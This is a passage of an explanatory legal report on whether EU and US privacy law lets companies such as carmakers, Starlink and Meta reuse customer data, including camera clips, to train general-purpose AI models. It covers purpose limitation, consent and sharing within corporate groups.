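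| Starlink (January 2026) | Personal information, for collaborators' models | Collaborators' "own independent purposes", in limited cases | On, with an opt-out | Allowed |
| Starlink (early 2026) | Browsing history, individual habits and location | None involving AI | Not shared with AI models | Not allowed |
| Tesla cars (February 2026) | Fleet-learning clips | Better driving software | Off until the owner consents | Unclear, because of the "any purpose" clause |
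| Tesla cars (February 2026) | Clips of serious safety events | Emergency help, roadside assistance and vehicle evaluation | On | Unclear; not among the stated purposes |
| Tesla robotaxis, early access | Exterior video, cabin video and sound | Testing, research and development | On | Unclear, because of the "any purpose" clause |
| Grok in Tesla cars (February 2026) | Conversations | Answering the driver | Sent when the driver uses Grok | Unclear; depends on SpacexAI's terms |
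| Meta AI glasses (July 2025) | Voice recordings and transcripts | Improving Meta's products, including Meta AI | On; wearers can delete them | Allowed |
| Meta AI glasses (2026) | Photos and videos kept in the phone's gallery | The wearer's own use | Not used for AI | Not allowed |
| Meta AI glasses (2026) | Photos and videos shared with Meta AI | Answering the wearer and, under Meta AI's policy, improving it | Sent when the wearer shares them | Unclear, but probably allowed |
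| 1X NEO | Data from household tasks | Building the robot's "base intelligence" | On, with an opt-out | Unclear |
| Roborock vacuums (2026) | Maps, device status and anonymised usage information | Running and improving the product | Maps and status collected | Unclear; no general training mentioned |

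## When does EU law let data collected for one purpose be used for another?

In the EU, the GDPR limits how a company may reuse customers' recordings that contain personal data, including to train a general-purpose AI model, whatever its terms or privacy policy allow. One of these limits is purpose limitation, the principle that governs the use of data for new purposes. Like the other principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, it still applies after a customer has consented (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*).

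### Stating a purpose and keeping to it

Article 5(1)(b) imposes two duties, together called purpose limitation. A controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The leading ruling on both duties is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The court held that a controller has to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly.

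The purpose must also be reasonably precise. In a 2013 opinion, the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, tells national regulators to expect some detail from developers, which could include the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer intends to sell it. By that standard, the "any purpose" clauses in Tesla's and Starlink's policies do not specify a purpose. The clauses cover data that the companies treat as non-personal, but the GDPR still applies if that data identifies someone.

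Compatibility matters only when the new purpose differs from the original one. A company can therefore avoid the question for future recordings by naming AI training as a purpose before it collects them. Starlink, for example, changed its policy in January 2026. Training an AI model on an EU customer's data from 2025 would be a new purpose, but for data from February 2026, Starlink could argue that it had announced the purpose in advance. It would still have to show that the purpose is specific enough and that the training has a legal basis.

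Funta and Kohlenz (2026) write that the GDPR allows changes of purpose under narrowly defined conditions. A controller can ask for fresh consent, or rely on a law that provides for the new use. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a case involving such a law, in which a Swedish civil court considered ordering a company to produce a staff register kept for tax inspections. No comparable law requires carmakers to give their clips to AI labs. Without fresh consent, a carmaker would have to show that training a general model is compatible with the reason it collected the clips.

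### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) lists five factors that the controller must consider:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the controller collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, particularly whether it includes sensitive categories such as health data, or data about criminal offences;
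4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Article 6(4)'s list of factors is open-ended and gives them no weights. In *Digi*, the CJEU explained that the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and keep the new use within what customers can legitimately expect. They also leave the controller some flexibility in managing its data.

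A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell the people concerned before doing so. Article 13(3) imposes this duty when the controller collected the data from those people directly, and Article 14(4) imposes it when the controller got the data from another source, such as a sister company. Telling people about a new purpose does not make it compatible with the original one.

Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis. Some rely on Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, under which a compatible use needs "no legal basis separate from" the original one. Others rely on the binding text of Article 6(1), which requires a legal basis for all processing and does not list compatibility as one.

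The CJEU quoted recital 50 in *Digi*, but in the part of the ruling about how long Digi could keep the data, it also said that any processing must respect the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the grounds in Article 6. That remark favours the stricter view but does not settle the matter, because the Hungarian court had not asked about it. A German court that ruled on Meta's AI training in 2025 also took the stricter view, while noting that some commentators disagree. A cautious carmaker would therefore identify a legal basis for the training itself. If owners had consented only to better driving software, recital 50 would not help the carmaker much anyway, because it would be relying on consent that did not cover training a chatbot.

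### Digi: a copy that was lawful to make and unlawful to keep

Digi was one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, then about €248,000, for breaching the rules on purpose limitation and storage.

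The CJEU treated the copying as further processing, which covers anything a controller does with data after collecting it. Digi had collected the data to sign up customers and provide their service. The court found a specific link between that purpose and the testing, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service. Customers would not be surprised that their provider fixed its database. The court saw nothing in the case file to suggest that the data was sensitive, that the testing harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Hungarian judges to check.

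Separately, Article 5(1)(e) allows a controller to keep data that identifies people only as long as it needs the data for its purpose. Digi's copy had served no purpose for nearly 18 months. The company said it had overlooked the database, but the court held that this made no difference.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that in March 2023 the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation but upheld the one on storage, and that the authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints. The court suggested that meeting one of the five factors might be enough to make a new purpose compatible with the original one. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to weigh the factors in the light of all the circumstances, and courts in other countries need not follow the Budapest court.

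*Digi* supports a carmaker that reuses clips to fix a fault in the software that recorded them, but it counts against one that keeps an archive for possible future uses. Once the engineers have finished with the clips, the carmaker needs a current reason to keep any that still identify people, and a sister company's possible interest next year is a weak reason.

### "Product improvement" as a reason

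Companies often describe the reuse of customer data as product improvement, a reason the CJEU considered in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The German competition authority had objected to Meta linking Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. Meta could not show valid consent, so the court examined other legal bases, including legitimate interests.

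The court accepted that making a product more efficient, and so more attractive, can be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights in Meta's case, because Meta's processing was very large in scale, affected users significantly and was not something they could reasonably expect. It was especially doubtful where the user was a child. It left the final assessment to the German judges.

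It also took a narrow view of the contract as a legal basis. Processing must be objectively indispensable to the main subject of the contract, and it is not enough for it to be useful or mentioned in the contract. A car can drive without its maker training a general model, so a carmaker could hardly rely on the sales contract to justify that training.

The ruling is an imperfect guide for cars. Meta was building detailed profiles of identified people, whereas a clip without an account number reveals little about the car's owner. But the court recognised an interest in improving "the product or service", and a general model that a lab offers to the public is a different product from the car. A carmaker could reply that its dashboard chatbot is part of the car. That would support training the chatbot to help drivers better, but it would not justify a lab also offering the resulting model to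 everyone else.

### The three-step test for legitimate interests

Legitimate interests is the most likely legal basis for training a model without consent. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB how a developer could show that this basis was appropriate for AI. In response, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 applies a three-step test from the CJEU's case law.

The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative, which most labs could do. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest.

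The processing must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. If the developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. The board asks regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data. This test is difficult for a lab that wants customers' footage of ordinary streets or kitchens, since Dyna Robotics obtained its million hours of video from other sources. A lab that wants footage of rare near misses, which nobody can ethically stage, has a better argument.

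Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on how private the data is, how many people it covers, whether some are children, and what could happen to them. The board says using location data can have a serious impact on people. It also gives a key role to what people can reasonably expect, which depends on whether the data was public, where the developer got it and whether the person has any relationship with the developer. The board adds that people do not necessarily expect AI training just because a privacy policy mentions it.

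A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add protections. The board's examples include masking personal details, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

The board left the compatibility test out of its opinion, saying only that the test may be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies. A carmaker that passes all three steps therefore has a legal basis for training, but if it collected the clips for another purpose, it must still show that training is compatible with that purpose.

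### Cologne: Meta's public posts

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three-step test to a general model. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public content that adults had posted on Facebook and Instagram, and on their interactions with its AI. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the court for an emergency order to stop Meta training on the public content, and the court refused on 23 May.

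In the judgment, which the association has published, the court accepted that Meta had a concrete interest in building an assistant suited to regional habits. The association argued that Meta could instead use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It also declined to set requirements that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training.

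In weighing the interests, the court relied heavily on the fact that the posts were already public and could be found through search engines. Training on them was therefore unlikely to cause the social or professional harm that can result from exposing private information. Users also had about six weeks to object, or could make their posts private. Meta would remove some identifying details, although both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous.

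The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for content posted from 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first public announcement. For earlier posts, training went far beyond the general product improvement that users might have anticipated. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that AI that improves an existing service is fundamentally different from a stand-alone model open to everyone. The court still allowed training on the older posts because users could object. It acknowledged that people who appear in someone else's posts often cannot object, but considered the danger of concrete harm to them small.

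The judgment is boldest on sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU had held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under this prohibition if the controller collects everything together and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's training data would contain such items, but concluded that where a developer does not target sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only after the affected person asks for removal. They borrowed this idea from a CJEU ruling on search engines, and noted that the CJEU might have to decide the point in full proceedings.

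Freshfields (2025), a law firm, called the dismissal convincing. Pesch (2025), a law professor, was much more critical in *AI hot mess*. Pesch says the court treated informal statements by a Meta manager as formal affirmations, which carry criminal penalties if false. According to Pesch, the judges could have considered informal statements, but should then have explained why they believed them. Pesch also objects to the weight the court gave to a one-page press release from the Irish regulator, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, gave this account of it.

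In these emergency proceedings, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The court decided within two weeks of the application and could not refer questions to the CJEU.

Hamburg's commissioner had announced urgent action against Meta at the hearing, according to Pesch, but dropped the plan after the judgment. A Dutch foundation then applied for a similar order in Schleswig-Holstein, a month after the training started. On 12 August 2025 the higher regional court there dismissed the application because the matter was not urgent enough. The Cologne judgment is the more detailed of the two emergency rulings, and neither binds a court that hears the full case.

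### Public posts and private footage

Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, sees the Cologne court's reasoning as guidance for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. Some of that reasoning would help a carmaker. The court readily accepted that building an AI assistant is a legitimate interest, and gave weight to the EU's stated ambition to lead in trustworthy AI. It also thought that details about a person that appear only once in a huge dataset would probably not reappear unchanged in a model's answers.

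The argument from publicity fails for private sensor footage. Nobody has published the carmaker's clip of the street with the worn lane markings, and no search engine can find it. The woman outside the clinic was in a public place, but she was visible only briefly to a few passers-by and did not choose to show herself to the world. Footage from inside a home or a car's cabin is even less like a public post.

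An opt-out is also harder to apply to car data. A carmaker can offer one to owners, and an effective opt-out would count in its favour, but the carmaker cannot notify passers-by directly. The Cologne court accepted a similar gap for people who appear in other users' posts, partly because the content was public and the risk small. In a carmaker's archive, the gap affects almost everyone outside the car.

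The carmaker also cannot rely on expectations in the way Meta did. The Cologne court held that users could expect the new use from the time Meta announced it to them. A carmaker could make a similar announcement to owners and apply the change to later clips, but the announcement would not reach pedestrians. A rule that protects sensitive data only after someone asks would also do little for pedestrians, because they would not know to ask.

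Meta's necessity argument was also specific to its data. Meta said it needed European users' posts to adapt its assistant to regional habits, and the court thought general web scraping would not serve that aim as well. A lab that needs ordinary street scenes can send out its own camera cars instead of using footage from customers' cars.

Most importantly, the court did not decide whether the training was compatible with the original purpose. Meta had not relied on Article 6(4), and the association's case did not focus on purpose limitation. The judgment therefore gives only weak support to a carmaker whose main difficulty is that it collected the clips for another purpose.

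### Testing the thirty-second clip

In the invented example, the carmaker collected the clip to improve lane and sign recognition. If it trains the next lane detector on the clip, the purpose has not changed, so the compatibility test does not apply. The test would apply if the car had sent the clip only so that engineers could find out why lane-keeping had failed that morning, and the carmaker later decided to train a better lane detector on it.

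The carmaker would have a good case for using the clip to train its lane detector. Diagnosing a fault and training the software not to repeat it are closely linked, much as testing and customer service were in *Digi*. An owner who reports a fault expects the maker to learn from it. The consequences for the people in the clip are slight, because a lane detector cannot describe them. The carmaker can also blur faces and number plates, and delete the clip after training.

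An opponent could object that Digi was repairing a service for the same customers whose data it copied, whereas a new lane detector also benefits people who buy cars years later. The woman and the child also have no relationship with the carmaker, and the clip shows them at a clinic, which may reveal something about their health. These are reasons to insist on blurring and prompt deletion, and the lane detector would probably pass with both in place.

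Reusing the data for a general model is much harder to justify. The carmaker's best argument that the purposes are linked is that a model that understands streets can later make its cars safer. But the carmaker could get that benefit by adapting a general model for the car. Offering the model to the public serves a separate commercial aim, and Hamburg's commissioner drew the line at that point in the Meta case.

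The context in which the clip was collected gives mixed support for reuse, because the carmaker's notice was broad but the owner's setting was narrower. The carmaker would have a stronger case if it had told owners about training general-purpose AI before uploading the clip, though the people in the street would still have had no warning.

The nature of the data is the same as before, but the general model would also learn from details that a lane detector doesn't use. Some of these, such as a person's presence at a clinic, may count as health data, which Article 6(4) specifically mentions. The carmaker would reply that it doesn't look for such details and that most clips don't contain them.

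The consequences are the most uncertain factor. One clip among 120 million will probably leave no recognisable trace, so the risk to any one person may be very small. Yet the EDPB warns that information from training data can remain in a model's parameters and sometimes come out again. Removing it is difficult, and any number of people could query the model. The carmaker could reduce this risk by blurring people and plates, dropping clips recorded near clinics or schools, testing whether the model reproduces training footage, and giving owners time to object.

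Taken together, these points favour the opponent. Safeguards can help the carmaker on the nature of the data and the consequences, but they do not make the two purposes more closely related or create a relationship with the people in the street. A carmaker that wants to train a general model would do better to state that purpose before collecting new clips and defend it under the three-step test.

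### The research exception

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further processing for scientific research or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include using no more data than necessary and, where the work allows it, using data that doesn't identify people.

A commercial lab could try to use this exception, because Recital 159 calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. A lab that used the clips to study how models learn to predict traffic, and published its findings, would have a reasonable claim.

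The research exception covers only the research purpose, not training a model for sale, even if researchers do the work. A lab that sold a model it had trained for an experiment would need to justify the sale as a further purpose. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, Meta's reasons included "research and innovation for social good", but the CJEU said it could not rule on this because the German court had not explained how it could justify the processing. The exception also deals only with whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, so on the stricter view of recital 50 a lab would still need a legal basis for the new use.

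Pesch suggests that AI companies could lawfully train and test models for research alone, then give regulators solid evidence about privacy risks before releasing anything. For camera footage, such tests could show whether a model reproduces faces or places from the clips.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. Developers would have to give people an unconditional right to object, which the EDPB's opinion treats as optional. Article 88c deals only with the legal basis, so if a company collected data to improve a lane detector, the article would not by itself make training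 a general-purpose model compatible with that original purpose.

Another of the Commission's proposed amendments would allow more repurposing, because it would treat scientific research as compatible with the original purpose whatever the outcome under the five factors. The proposal's definition of research includes work that supports innovation, even if it has a commercial aim. The work would also have to aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. An AI lab could argue that developing a general model meets this definition, and courts would have to decide how much a lab must share for its work to count as adding to general knowledge.

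The proposal would also relax the ban on using sensitive data to develop AI. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching others. The carmaker would therefore have to look for clips like the one outside the clinic, whereas under the Cologne approach it could wait for the woman to ask.

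The Digital Omnibus is not yet law. White reported in October 2026 that the member states' governments had finalised their negotiating position. They still need to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, and the current versions of Articles 5, 6 and 9 apply until the amendments take effect.

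## Does a customer's agreement cover training a general model?

Consent is the simplest way to justify using data for a new purpose. If a car owner knowingly agrees to let a lab train a general-purpose model on her clips, the carmaker no longer has to argue that this is compatible with improving lane recognition. Most companies have some kind of agreement, such as a setting the customer turned on or a policy she never objected to, but few of these would cover training a general model under the GDPR. In the United States, legality depends mainly on whether the company kept its promises to customers, although in California it now also depends on what the customer could reasonably have expected.

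### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what a person wants. Consent is freely given if she can refuse without being worse off, specific if she agrees to each purpose separately, and informed if she knows who will use the data and why. It is unambiguous if she does something clear, such as ticking a box. The company must be able to prove that she consented, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing.

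Tesla's Data Sharing setting meets much of this definition for driving software. Owners have to turn it on, and an older Model 3 manual told them to touch "Yes" for each type of data before submitting their answer. They can turn it off on the same touchscreen, but this stops only future uploads because Tesla keeps no link between earlier clips and their cars. Tesla also tells owners what the clips are for and offers separate choices for the cabin camera and for sound.

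The same setting would not be valid consent to train a general model. An owner who agrees to help cars recognise traffic lights has not agreed to help a chatbot describe streets, and she doesn't know which lab would receive her clips. Broader wording in the notice she accepted with the car would not make her consent valid, because the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) require separate consent for specific purposes, which cannot be bundled with the purchase or lease.

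In the EU, Starlink's opt-out cannot amount to consent. Starlink turns on AI training by default, and the GDPR's preamble says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent. The CJEU applied the same principle in *Planet49* (2019), when it held that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies.

Starlink's opt-out has other weaknesses. Starlink does not name the "third-party collaborators", and customers cannot accept product improvement while refusing marketing. Current customers can easily change the setting. But Jud reports that Starlink generally keeps account data for two years after an account closes, and former customers may no longer be able to open the settings page.

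Starlink could still try to rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. An opt-out would then count as a safeguard in the three-step test.

### Data taken from a device

Another EU law restricts this choice of legal basis for data that a company reads from a customer's device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's "terminal equipment" or reads it from there. The term covers devices connected to a public telecommunications network. The two exceptions are when the company's sole purpose is to transmit a communication, and when access is strictly necessary for an online service that the user explicitly requested.

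The EDPB treats a connected car as terminal equipment, like a computer or a smart TV. The legal definition also covers satellite earth stations, which appear to include a Starlink dish. Article 5(3) applies whether or not the information is personal data, so Tesla's "any purpose" clause for non-personal information does not remove the need for consent to take a clip from a car in the EU.

Navigation clearly fits the second exception because a car cannot give directions without using its location. Training a future lane detector is not strictly necessary to steer the car today, and training a general model has even less to do with what the driver requested.

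The guidelines are strictest on reuse. If a company obtained data under Article 5(3), whether by consent or under an exception, the board allows it to use the data for a new purpose only with fresh consent or under an EU or national law that protects certain public objectives. The board adds that "the initial consent will never legitimise further processing". In its example, a company that collected telemetry for maintenance may not pass it to motor insurers for driver profiles without the user's consent. An AI lab that wanted the same telemetry would be in much the same position as the insurers.

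If the board is right, carmakers cannot use the five-factor compatibility test for data taken from a car. Even using data collected to diagnose a lane-keeping fault to train a better lane detector would need new consent, although it would probably pass the test. The board reasons that the ePrivacy Directive would offer little protection if a company could get consent for one purpose and then use the data for another by calling it compatible.

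DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, objected that the draft guidelines left companies with few legal bases besides consent and contractual necessity, and forbade reuse under the compatibility test. Some respondents asked the board to put all the GDPR's legal bases on an equal footing, but it refused, according to *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles following Public Consultation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The guidelines carry weight with regulators but do not bind courts, so a carmaker could still challenge them.

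A carmaker would have a better argument about street footage. The board's guidelines exclude parking cameras and dashcams because each member state has its own rules on filming public places, so the passage on reuse does not directly govern the clip of the clinic. But Article 5(3) still applies to reading the clip from the car, and the board's reasoning does not depend on whether the data is a video or a speed reading.

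Tesla's notice is inconsistent on this point. Tesla says it needs the owner's consent to receive fleet-learning clips, which fits Article 5(3). But in its table of legal bases, it justifies using "AI data" by its contract with the owner and its legitimate interests, and does not mention consent. The board says companies cannot use these GDPR grounds to lower the protection of Article 5(3).

For Starlink, the answer depends on where the data comes from. Measurements read from the dish may fall under the exception for transmission when Starlink uses them to run the connection, but not when it uses them to train AI. Payment records and support calls do not come from reading the dish, so Starlink could still try the compatibility test for them.

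### Who agrees in a shared car?

A car may have several owners and many drivers over its life, but its data-sharing settings usually reflect one person's decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warns that a maker may inform only the owner, and that consent may be hard to get from people who drive a second-hand, leased, rented or borrowed car. The board calls the likely result "low-quality" consent.

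A factory reset removes the owner's personal data from a Tesla. If an owner sells the car without doing one, it could go on uploading clips based on the seller's consent. The buyer would not have agreed to the uploads, so Tesla could not show their consent. A maker could avoid this by asking again whenever a car gets a new owner, or by letting consent expire after a fixed period.

Someone who rents a car for a weekend is even less likely to check the settings for a choice the rental company made months earlier. Tesla can ask temporary users directly, since its robotaxi notice lets riders choose in the app whether to share cabin camera data.

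Tesla doesn't ask passengers in privately owned cars to consent to sound recordings. It leaves that to the owner. But if Tesla relies on consent for recordings that identify passengers, it is still responsible for proving that each passenger consented. A driver's assurance is weak proof, particularly if the passenger knows only that the car can detect sirens.

Consent is even harder to obtain for children's data. When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's approval below the age of 16, which member states may lower to 13. Tesla says its services are not directed at under-16s and asks them not to provide information, but a six-year-old talking in the back seat cannot follow that request. California treats personal information as sensitive if the company knows it concerns someone under 16, and a company that deliberately ignores a child's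 age counts as knowing it.

### Agree or lose features

Owners can ask Tesla to stop collecting vehicle data, but Tesla does this by deactivating the car's connection. The owner then loses over-the-air software updates, remote services, voice commands and internet radio. Tesla warns that the car may suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability" because Tesla could no longer alert the owner to faults in real time. Axios' *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* quoted the same warning in September 2023. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that rated the privacy practices of 25 car brands, said this "doesn't feel like much of a choice".

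The criticism is fair for vehicle data but doesn't apply to camera clips. Tesla exempts the in-car Data Sharing choices from the warning, so an owner can refuse to share fleet-learning clips and keep the car connected. Refusing to share road data does affect real-time traffic and intelligent routing, which rely on it. If an owner does share road data, Tesla may pass it to partners even when she isn't using a feature that needs it.

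Some of the losses are unavoidable, since a car without a connection cannot download an update. But Tesla could in principle let a car receive updates without sending telemetry, or send only fault reports. Owners who object to one use of their vehicle data currently have to give up the whole connection. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU said that users must be free to refuse particular uses of their data that the contract doesn't need without giving up the service entirely. If Tesla relied on consent to use vehicle data for product improvement, it would have difficulty showing that owners had consented freely.

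### The American approach

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its traditional approach is notice and choice, in which a company publishes its data practices and customers decide whether to buy. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, including broken privacy promises.

In a 2024 post, FTC staff warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it begins using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The FTC alleged that the company had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent.

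By this standard, a company takes a greater risk when it applies new terms to data it already holds than when it applies them only to future data. Starlink published its January 2026 change and offered an opt-out, so the change was not secret, but it would still be retroactive if Starlink trained models on personal information collected under the previous policy. Tesla would come close to the conduct the staff described if it permitted general training on old clips merely by posting a newly dated notice.

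The post was still on the FTC's website in May 2026, although the agency has removed other guidance from the same period. Common Dreams, citing Wired, reported that the FTC had deleted four years of business guidance, including material on AI, under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson. A staff post is not law, but the law behind this one has not changed. The main question is how willing the commissioners are to enforce it.

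The FTC's first privacy case of this kind under Ferguson concerned data that ended up in AI training. In March 2026, the FTC alleged that the dating service OkCupid had violated its privacy policy by giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos because OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported that the recipient, Clarifai, used the photos to train facial-recognition models. OkCupid paid no fine. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also lacks the compliance programme and customer notices that many earlier orders required.

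The OkCupid case shows that the FTC still acts when a company breaks a promise about data. It is weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat a company that changes its terms first, since OkCupid had not rewritten its policy before sharing the photos. Under pure notice and choice, the FTC would have fewer grounds to act against a company that promises little.

FTC orders may not last, either. In 2022, the agency penalised Twitter, now X, for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for account security. In May 2026, X, which belongs to the same group as SpacexAI, asked the FTC to set aside or modify the 2022 order, according to *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* (Budington, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the request.

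### California's reasonable expectations

California requires more than notice and choice. Under rules in force since 2023, with amendments from January 2026, the state's privacy regulator, CPPA (2026), requires a company's purposes to match what consumers reasonably expect. Those expectations depend on the consumer's relationship with the company, the kind and amount of data, how the company obtained it, how clearly it explained the purpose, and how obvious it is that other companies are involved. In an example close to the problem of affiliated labs, the agency says people who give a company data while using its product may not expect it to use that data for a different product offered by the company or a subsidiary.

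A company can also use data for another purpose it has disclosed, provided the purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. For example, the agency says that repairing errors in a service the customer requested is strongly linked to the original purpose, while using data from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial-recognition service is weakly linked.

Training a lane detector on driving clips is closer to the repair example, while training a general model for the public is closer to the facial-recognition example. A carmaker could argue that California's list of accepted business purposes includes internal research for technological development. As in the EU, that argument is much stronger for a model built for the car than for a chatbot that a sister company sells to everyone.

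If the new purpose fails this test, the company needs consent, and a consumer's silence doesn't count as consent. According to JD Supra's *CPPA Issues Final Statement of Reasons for Amended CCPA Regulations*, the agency's position is that notifying consumers of an incompatible purpose is not enough, and the company needs a true opt-in. Starlink's opt-out would therefore be enough in California only if customers could reasonably expect the training, or if it were compatible with the reason Starlink collected the data. Using support conversations to improve a support chatbot might qualify, but letting unnamed companies train models for their own purposes probably would not.

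California has begun to enforce these limits. In *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with General Motors, subject to court approval, and said that companies "can't just hold on to data and use it later for another purpose".

### What people understand and what they choose

Surveys suggest that few customers know what they have accepted. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), a survey of 5,101 US adults, 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, and 56% said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading the privacy policy. Among those who had heard of AI, 80% expected that companies using it would use personal information in ways people had not originally intended.

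People who know about AI training may still not want it. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb, which campaigns against Meta's AI training, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. About three-quarters had heard of Meta's plans, but only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. noyb had an interest in the result, and car owners may have different views from social media users. Even so, the figure makes it hard to treat a failure to opt out as approval.

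Default settings explain much of the gap between what people want and what they appear to accept. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More visitors accepted tracking when they could only accept or decline than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers concluded that if notices asked for consent to each purpose with nothing selected in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

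A low opt-in rate does not prove that everyone else objects. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Many of those who did not opt in were apparently willing but did nothing. A carmaker could fairly say the same of some owners who never open the Data Sharing menu. Asking every owner directly, with no answer selected, would address this and give the carmaker better evidence of consent.

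### Does asking for consent starve safety systems?

Carmakers' strongest objection to opt-in is that safety software depends on rare events. Suppose a million cars each drive 12,000 kilometres a year, and one kind of near miss happens once every 100 million kilometres. The fleet would record about 120 examples a year. If only a tenth of owners shared their clips, the carmaker would receive about 12, and would need ten years to match one year of data from the full fleet. The drivers who agreed might also not be typical.

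That drawback is real, but Tesla and Volkswagen both ask for consent and still collect clips for driver assistance. Tesla also receives clips of collisions and airbag deployments, the events most directly connected with injury, even when the customer has not turned on Data Sharing. If lawmakers decided that near misses were equally important, they could require carmakers to share data on them for road safety. A legal requirement is one of the two routes to reuse that the EDPB accepts.

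The objection also doesn't support general training, because a carmaker could offer separate choices for driving software and general-purpose AI. Owners could then refuse the second without taking anything away from the safety system. With a single setting for both, an owner who distrusted chatbots would have to stop sharing the clips that help her car brake for a child.

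## What changes when the model belongs to a sister company?

In the example of the clip filmed outside a clinic, the carmaker and the lab asking for its archive belong to the same group. EU data protection law treats each company in a group as separately responsible, so the carmaker needs as good a reason to give the clip to its sister company as to an unrelated one. American law leaves more to the privacy policy, which often allows sharing within the group.

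### No exemption for corporate groups

The GDPR counts disclosing personal data as processing, and all processing needs a legal basis. The carmaker therefore needs a basis for sending the clip, and the sister company needs its own for training on it. If the carmaker collected the clip to improve lane recognition, it must also get fresh consent or show that handing the clip over is compatible with that purpose. The carmaker also has to tell owners who receives their data, at least by category.

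The GDPR's closest thing to a group privilege is Recital 48 in its preamble, which says companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing personal data "for internal administrative purposes", such as keeping all customer records in one system. Training a model for the public is not an administrative purpose. The GDPR defines a group as a controlling undertaking and the undertakings it controls. This clearly covers a parent and its subsidiaries but may not cover two companies that share a dominant shareholder.

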